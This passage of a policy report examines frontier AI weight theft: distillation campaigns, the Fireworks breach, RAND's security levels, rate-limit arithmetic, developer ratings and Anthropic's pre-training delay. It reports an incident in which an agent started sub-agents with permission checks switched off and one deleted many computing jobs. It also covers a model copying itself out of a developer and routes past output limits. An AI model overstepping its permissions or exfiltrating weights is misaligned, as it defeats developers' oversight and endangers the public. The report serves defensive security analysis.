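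The campaigns continued after the memo. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. The campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's report of the letter. Anthropic called it "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

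That campaign began the day before Kratsios signed the memo and lasted 45 days. It averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for an ordinary customer. Because each account may seem harmless on its own, a developer has to look for coordination between accounts. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the administration accused Moonshot of distilling another Anthropic model, Fable.

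These counts of the distillers' requests don't measure how much better the resulting models became, and many of the exchanges could have been useless for training.

### Unfinished models at Fireworks

Fireworks AI helps more than 10,000 customers run AI models, mostly open-weight ones. In early October 2026, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language report, reports that when the company began notifying customers on 7 October, it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 9 November, however, the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports. "Secrets" here means the digital keys that let people and programs into other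 systems.

A separate break-in followed on 24 October, when intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and exposed more customer data. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the intruders also compromised model weights, and 林 says the weights were incomplete.

The Fireworks breach is confirmed to have reached private weights, which makes it more serious for this report's purposes than the access to Mythos, but it is not a confirmed theft of a frontier model. Public accounts do not specify which models the intruders reached, or whether they copied the files or only had access to them. Fireworks' business centres on open-weight models, so the unfinished models were probably customers' adaptations of those. Greig writes that investigators linked the early October attack to a financially motivated criminal group, so there is no indication of a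 state operation.

### What the absence of confirmed cases shows

A theft becomes public only if someone notices it, works out what the thief took and chooses to disclose it. Even the lesser incidents often took a long time to become public.

| Incident | When it began | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messaging system | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Over a year |
| Ding's uploads from Google | May 2022 | March 2024 (indictment) | 22 months |
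| Exposed xAI key | By 2 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 | Two months |
| Use of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Under three weeks |
| Access to Fireworks customers' models | Early October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | About a month |

None of these incidents has been shown to be the work of a foreign intelligence service, which would try much harder to stay hidden. Outside AI, such intrusions have gone unnoticed for years. In 2018 the hotel company Marriott discovered that hackers had been inside its Starwood reservation system since 2014, and US officials later blamed China. A theft of weights is probably easiest to notice while the weights are being transferred, but a patient thief could spread the transfer over months.

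Even a developer that discovered a theft might not disclose it. Admitting the loss of its best model would alarm customers and investors, and until recently few rules required it to tell anyone. A government that learned of the theft through its own spying might also keep quiet to protect the source. Some officials may therefore know of cases that the public does not.

The other explanation is that few people have seriously tried, or that those who tried have failed. A state may be satisfied with open models and distillation, and criminals can sell stolen access without taking the weights. Until recently, weights may also have been less valuable to hackers than other targets, such as military networks. For the most capable states, lack of interest is a more convincing explanation than failure, because few specialists think developers' defences could reliably stop them.

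How much the silence proves depends on how likely a theft would have been to come to light. Let p be the probability that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, as estimated before looking at the public record, and d the probability that such a theft would be public knowledge by now. If no theft is publicly known, the revised probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that before considering the lack of public reports, we think there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen a leading model. If the thief wanted to publish the weights or sell them widely, the theft might have an 80% chance of becoming public, and the lack of any report would cut the estimate to about 8%. If a state used the model in secret, the chance of the theft becoming public might be only 10%, and the estimate would fall only to about 28%. The public record is therefore good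 evidence that no one has stolen a leading model and circulated it widely, but very weak evidence that no state has stolen one for secret use.

Alibaba's distillation campaign suggests that it did not have Claude's weights in the spring of 2026, since its operators would then have had little reason to run 25,000 fraudulent accounts to question the same model. A Chinese intelligence service could still have stolen the weights without sharing them with a company. If it did share them, outsiders might never find out, because they would probably attribute any resemblance to Claude in Alibaba's next model to distillation.

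## The five security levels and what each requires

How hard it is to steal a model's weights depends on the attacker. Developers and officials now mostly discuss this using a scale that RAND published in May 2024, which grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop an OC3 attacker. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* calls the scale "widely accepted" and reports that the two companies are at or just below SL3.

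RAND wanted to make developers' promises easier to compare. Several companies had pledged to match their security to the dangers of each model, but they couldn't publish their full plans without helping attackers. General security frameworks increasingly left each organisation to set its own requirements. As a result, two companies could promise to keep out the same attacker while planning very different defences.

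### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six security experts from industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats (the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or helps others steal).

RAND compiled 38 attack routes from the interviews and published sources. It included a route if there was evidence of successful use, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work. The routes fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are methods specific to AI, access to data or networks that are hard to reach, physical access, attacks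 through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

The experts then scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft usually combines several routes. For example, according to a RAND press release (2024), an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has a more than 80% chance.

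These scores largely determine which defences belong to which level. A defence against a route first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that route. Bribing or persuading an employee, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Placing a trained recruit in a sensitive job scores 1 for the first three grades and 3 for OC4, so it becomes a concern at SL4. This is one of eight routes, out of 38, that are realistic only for OC4 or OC5. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because defences affect one another and a system needs some that still work when others fail.

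### The five grades of attacker

Each grade describes the size of an operation. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
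| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
| OC4 | Leading states, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
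| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The same intelligence service can appear in the last two rows, OC4 and OC5. The top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but mount only a handful at OC5. The grade a developer faces therefore depends on how badly a state wants the developer's weights.

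States can do more than the budgets indicate. An intelligence service that already knows of a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against another target for little extra money, whereas a criminal group may first have to find or buy it.

### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 should stop amateurs, as well as experienced hackers who try the same attack on thousands of targets. A company at this level encrypts the weights, restricts and logs access to them, and requires staff to log in with more than a password. It installs software updates within about two weeks and reviews its own security at least once a year. Much of this comes with modern cloud services. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard products, because tools they build themselves are more likely to create weaknesses than remove them.

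SL2 should stop a competent professional who is looking for an easy target. The weights now stay on servers, never on laptops, and a separate system protects the keys that decrypt them. Staff who work with the weights log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a code sent by text message. The company searches its network for stray copies and logs sensitive activity in a record that nobody can edit. It sends its employees fake phishing emails to see who needs more training, and keeps a qualified response team on call day and night.

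An outside firm must also run a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses, before the company can consider the system secure. Most of these measures are familiar to any security team. The difficulty at SL2 is applying them everywhere, because an opportunist can get in through one forgotten server or one account without the extra login check.

### SL3: insiders and organised crime

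An SL2 company can give its whole development team access to the weights. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system, but SL2 is not designed to stop them. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took confidential documents from Google, didn't need to break in because Google had given him access.

RAND puts insiders at SL3, alongside professional criminal groups, because defending against either costs about the same. Many defences also work against both. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop can do whatever the employee can, so limiting the harm one employee could do also limits the harm the outsider could do.

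The most important change at SL3 is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weight files directly. RAND offers three ways for them to work instead:

- They use a small set of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. The check has to be thorough, because a function that reveals a single weight at a time could reveal all of them if someone ran it often enough.
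- They run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data can come out.
- They work freely in a room with no network connection, where guards stop anyone from bringing in or taking out electronic devices.

The third option suits researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings, but it is expensive and hard to offer to many people. RAND warned that popular software for debugging and studying models gave full access to the weights, so companies would have to change how some researchers work.

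SL3 also reduces the number of people with access. RAND suggests giving at most 100 people access to the limited-output server, 50 access to the isolated room and 20 permission to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so a dishonest engineer can't quietly remove a safeguard.

The company checks the background of every employee and repeats the screening every six months for those with access to the weights. It also makes suspicious behaviour easy to report. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

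At SL3, the company expects some defences to fail, so it maintains two independent layers, each of which should keep the weights safe if the other fails. It also hires an elite outside team to attack the system, and gives the team employee credentials and the source code so that it can act as an insider.

### SL4: isolation and hardware

An OC4 attacker probably has a stock of software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, so installing updates promptly is not enough. RAND recommends keeping the weights' connections to other systems few enough for specialists to inspect, often by hand. The weights sit in protected setups that are physically separate from everything else, with a few defined connections to the outside. A setup can be a single machine or a whole data centre. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet this requirement.

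SL4 also requires hardware rather than software to enforce the rules at critical points. An attacker who controls a server can switch off a program that limits outgoing data, but can't make a slow cable carry more. Simple purpose-built chips that can't run arbitrary code handle requests to the model. Activity logs travel over one-way links to a separate network, so an intruder can't erase them. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines.

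The weights also need protection while the model is running, when a computer normally holds them unencrypted in memory. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip that runs nothing but approved code. Experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, though RAND found that versions for AI chips were new and did not yet protect against someone with physical access to the hardware.

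SL4 also has stricter personnel requirements. RAND recommends a security team of about 100, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attacks. For staff with direct access to the weights, it suggests a programme like the Defense Department's reliability checks for people who work with nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, since a state can use investment to apply pressure. The security team can veto commercially important changes. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

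### How much a limit on output helps

A limit on output, or rate limit, caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A two-terabyte model, which can leave in about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, is 16 trillion bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, the transfer takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds

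or about 185 days. An attacker could finish the faster transfer overnight, but the slower one leaves the company half a year to notice.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND assumes that a copy with each weight cut to four bits would still work reasonably well, and that as little as a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the four-bit copy is one sixteenth the size of the original. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests capping total yearly output at 5% of the size of the weights, or about 25 kilobits per second for a two-terabyte model.

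| Limit | Full file (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) | Quarter of the four-bit copy (0.125 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 5% of the full file per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The limit has to cover all connections together, because an attacker could control more than one account. One of RAND's examples for the SL3 server suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights per year. Another gives researchers a gigabyte each per month, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 160 years to remove two terabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take the smallest copy in the table in two and a half months.

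Experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they prevented theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views make sense for different uses. At about four bytes of text per token, 25 kilobits per second allows roughly 800 tokens a second. That might suit a small research group, but a popular chatbot would need far more. A company running one could use many protected setups, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into several could take a different part of the model from each.

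*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for signs of theft. This is meant to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by making covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

### SL5: the most capable states

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not believe that standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

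SL5 therefore requires the weights to be kept in one of two places. One is a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by any means, including on paper. The other is a tamper-resistant device that runs the model and permits limited further training but cannot release the weights. Organisations already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to store their most valuable encryption keys. RAND expected every model in everyday use to run on such a device, but it knew of none built for AI.

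The remaining measures are close to those that protect government secrets. Armed guards watch the site, and nobody works on the system alone. The company writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally trustworthy source. It provides physical protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material, because an attacker at this level might threaten them. Nobody can recover a lost key to the weights, because a recovery process would give an attacker another way in. If the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule. The number of independent layers rises to eight.

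Much of the necessary technology is still missing. Gekker and colleagues asked experts in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

### From benchmarks to standards

RAND's 2024 lists describe many measures only by example. Researchers have since begun to turn these measures into formal requirements, mostly by adapting Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single requirement, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organisation decides which actions.

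RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls adapted from the catalogue. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. The original 38 routes included a similar number, 30, that were not suited only to states. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. In 2024 it similarly estimated that companies could adopt its most urgent recommendations within a year, though none was in wide use at the time.

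Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

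RAND had assumed that customers would need to reach a model online. The task force instead has in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sale. Such a company can isolate its model more easily. The draft describes a network cut off from the outside world, with "weight enclaves" inside it that hold the most sensitive models. Physical limits on each enclave's outgoing connections should prevent theft even if every other defence fails. AI-generated experiments run elsewhere on the network, away from the weights.

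But the design could make training much harder. Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and staff must carry any large amount of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Some developers might want to train a model across several data centres, which exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible under their rules, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

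The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips are another obstacle, because their makers' security guarantees still exclude physical attacks. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but defers specific defences against this to a later version.

SL4 seems to have received less attention. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST and CAISI write voluntary standards with three levels, two of which correspond to SL4 and SL5. It focuses mainly on tampering, such as a hidden instruction that makes a model serve someone other than its owner. Altering a model may be easier than stealing it because the attacker needs to get only a small amount of data in, which a limit on output doesn't prevent.

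Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to unpublished research methods, with separate levels for the methods and the weights. A company could keep its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels to be more disruptive for methods than for weights, because researchers carry methods in their heads and discuss them every day. Protecting the methods could mean restricting whom researchers talk to and where they travel.

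### Where the scale is weakest

The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. They largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only about details of SL3. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no defence could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people could safely have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

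Public evidence can't settle these arguments, because many of the relevant attacks are secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND warned that its scores might underestimate the threat. RAND also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state, so the scale understates how hard it would be to protect a developer whose own government might break in or seize its equipment.

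A company could complete every item on a list and still lose its weights. The categories of attack are largely independent, so excellent software security does little to stop a thief with a key to the data centre. A thief could also bypass every other protection by stealing one badly protected extra copy. The lists are better for finding gaps than for proving that a system is safe.

The definitions themselves promise less than they may seem to. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, and RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95% of OC4 operations, and ten independent ones target it in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

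1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The company would have met the definition and still faced a serious risk. Real attempts are not fully independent. A defence that defeats one may defeat others like it, but a state can also learn from its failures.

The scores may also be out of date. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cyber security capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, they would have doubled about six times since RAND published its scores. RAND defines its attackers by people, time and money, and a capable AI model lets an attacker do more with the same resources. If a route that scored 1 for OC2 in 2024 now deserves a 2, RAND's rule would require defence against it at SL2 instead of SL3. A company at SL2 that lacks this defence could then fall below that level, even if its security hasn't changed.

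AI helps attackers most with finding flaws in software and writing convincing messages, and much less with getting past a guard. Defenders can also use it to find their own flaws first. But the lower levels rely heavily on ordinary software and on installing updates within days or weeks, so AI has probably weakened them the most.

RAND expected security teams to adapt its 2024 lists, since a company might achieve the same protection by other means, and called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It also left open which models need which level. The 262 controls for SL3 are more definite, but they are also a research organisation's proposal, which no company has to follow. How much a developer's rating means therefore depends on which version was used and who did the checking. Daily Sabah's report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 relies on two unnamed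 people, and Reuters could not verify it.

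## How well the leading developers are protected and what more would cost

A Financial Times article in December 2026 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3, based on unpublished security assessments. Press accounts don't specify who made the assessments, how much access the assessors had, or which version of RAND's lists they used.

One named expert supports the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She may be drawing on the same assessments, so her view isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

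"Slightly below" could cover quite different situations. A company with 250 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls in place would be slightly below the level by that count, but how much the gap helped a thief would depend on which 12 controls were missing.

In their replies, as reported by Proto Thema, the companies did not dispute the rating or offer another. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

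### What the developers promise

Anthropic's own account of its defences is broadly consistent with the reported rating. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangers, uses AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is less demanding than RAND's similarly named SL3. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but explicitly not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the excluded attackers.

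The risk report lists ten controls on access to the weights. Some resemble RAND's SL3 measures, such as approval by two people and a limit on outgoing data. RAND lists others, such as hardware security keys, at SL2. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether the limit on outgoing data has exceptions.

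The report also describes a lapse on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task there, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but rud.is reports that its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An agent that copied files would have been harder to notice, though the limit on outgoing data might have stopped the copy from leaving.

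OpenAI has published less about its defences. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that in 2025 the company kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, introduced biometric checks, and tightened entry to data centres. The company also adopted "information tenting", under which employees can discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. These measures belong in a serious defence against insiders, but the public doesn't know how thoroughly OpenAI applies them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models with dangerous capabilities but doesn't tie them to RAND's levels.

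The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for several kinds of dangerous model, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The recommendations apply once a model reaches the relevant capability, and Google has not published evidence of the level it has achieved. xAI's 2025 framework claims enough security to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models, but gives little detail to support the claim. Meta's framework from the same year promises to protect its riskiest models against theft, but does not specify how strong that protection must be.

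| Developer | Attackers or level named in its own framework | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | At or slightly below SL3 |
| OpenAI | No RAND level (2025) | At or slightly below SL3 |
| Google | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model (2025) | None |
| xAI | Attackers without state backing (2025) | None |
| Meta | Not specified (2025) | None |

Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have published too little for an outsider to judge how well they protect their weights. Linwei Ding's uploads showed that Google failed to notice an insider in 2022 and 2023, and the exposed xAI key showed carelessness with credentials in 2025, but neither incident shows how hard it would be to reach the weights today.

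Ratings by outside groups don't establish how well developers are protected, because raters mostly have to rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for overall safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D. Those grades combine many subjects, from governance to research, and can't be converted into security levels.

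Companies that disclose more also expose more of their failings. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google because they often reveal things that embarrass the company. But thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for such reports that xAI or Meta, or the other three companies, would find hard to game. A lack of bad news about Meta's weights therefore doesn't show that they are safer than Anthropic's.

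### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of what better security requires. It began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences because Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly.

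Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless it has been allowed.

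On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the main purpose was to gain time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human values. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

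Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had by then moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters and now requires staff to use them for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similarly secure environments, which would protect its methods as well as its weights. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

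Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, other developers probably have thousands of similar flaws, and the public doesn't know how many they have fixed. The figure is hard to interpret because a flaw that gives direct access to the weights counts the same as one in an office calendar.

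Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* sharply criticised the announcement, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already told investors that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month to harden its weights against theft. Tech Trenches nonetheless believes that the schedule really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

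Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The delay will therefore affect a later model, and nobody can yet measure its cost. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop them if they prove too expensive.

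### What higher security would cost

No developer has published a price for reaching SL4, and most of the burden would fall outside security budgets. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models.

Much of the burden of tighter security is lost research time. AI researchers learn by running experiments, looking at the results and trying again. If approvals and data transfers stretch that cycle from two days to three, a team completes a third fewer experiments in the same period, for the same spending on salaries and chips. Researchers who lose access to the weights may also have to ask the few colleagues who still have it to do some of their work, which makes those colleagues a bottleneck.

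The progress lost to a delay also depends on how fast the field is moving. The non-profit METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a developer that loses six weeks of work in late 2026 loses as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks a year before. The loss from Anthropic's delay is probably smaller, because research continues and the later model can use its results.

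Guarding against attacks through suppliers also costs money. Anthropic is replacing some third-party software with its own, and Claude speeds up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei described this. Fewer outsiders have looked for flaws in new in-house code than in a widely used product, so the change improves security only if Anthropic tests its replacements well.

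Data centres are harder to replace than software. Anthropic warned in its August report that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A developer that trained models only in well-secured data centres would have fewer chips, at a time when chips limit its growth.

Then there are the customers, who expect a model to answer at any hour. RAND's illustrative SL4 limit for a two-terabyte model allows about 800 tokens a second from each protected setup. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, a setup can serve 16 people at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would then need

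1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 setups

each with its own copy of the weights. Hardware big enough to hold such a model can usually produce thousands of tokens a second, so most of its capacity would sit idle. The developer could instead sell smaller models under a looser limit and keep its best one for internal work, which protects the best model at the price of the income from selling it.

### Why paying alone is hard

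Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that slows down alone can soon fall behind. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

A simple example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Two developers, A and B, have equally good models, and each makes $10 billion a year. Delaying a model to improve security would save a developer $0.5 billion in expected losses from theft. But if only one of them delays, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. Their yearly earnings, in billions of dollars, are then:

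| | B delays | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A 10.5, B 10.5 | A 8.5, B 12 |
| A carries on | A 12, B 8.5 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1.5 billion more by carrying on, and the same is true for B. So both carry on and earn $10 billion each, although they would each earn more if both delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when better security would pay for itself, so it adds to the problem that developers don't bear the public's losses.

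One company's security effort also reduces the public's risk by less than it reduces the company's own, since a thief who wants a frontier model can go to whichever developer is easiest to rob. Suppose five developers have comparable models and each runs an independent 10% risk of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is about 41%. That chance falls only to about 36% if one developer cuts its risk to 2%, but to about 10% if all five do. Mathur reports that Amodei used a similar argument to call for legislation, saying that one company's failure could endanger the public even if most of the others followed safety standards.

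### Security as a commercial asset

Anthropic did delay on its own, contrary to what one would expect from the example. One explanation is that the company expects to lose less than $2 billion in business, or to gain more than $0.5 billion in protection. It could expect either for commercial reasons.

Leading developers have a commercial reason to buy a good deal of security without being forced to, because rivals want to copy their models. The Decoder links OpenAI's 2025 security measures to accusations that DeepSeek had distilled its models, though OpenAI said it was not responding to a specific incident. Keeping internal systems offline doesn't stop distillation, but it protects unreleased models and the methods behind them.

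A reputation for care can also bring in staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If rivals copied Anthropic's security in this way, Anthropic would no longer be the only one paying for it. But his evidence comes from his own recruiting experience and concerns responsible practices in general. Weight security may spread less easily, because job applicants can't inspect it.

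Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Amodei has described other postponements as "costly delays" in launching models both inside the company and to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He estimated that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

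Developers have much less commercial reason to guard against a foreign intelligence service, which would take few of their customers. A developer guided by profit would therefore pay for protection against criminals, corporate spies and dishonest employees, but not for the far more expensive measures needed only against a state attacker. The reported ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

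## What officials need to know and what they can offer in return

Officials who want to set security requirements for AI developers, or help developers meet them, need facts that only the companies have, such as which models exist, who can copy them and what security failures have already occurred. The companies know much less than governments do about the plans of foreign intelligence services, and could use that information. So far, officials have asked many more questions in public than developers have answered there.

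### What Congress asked in 2026

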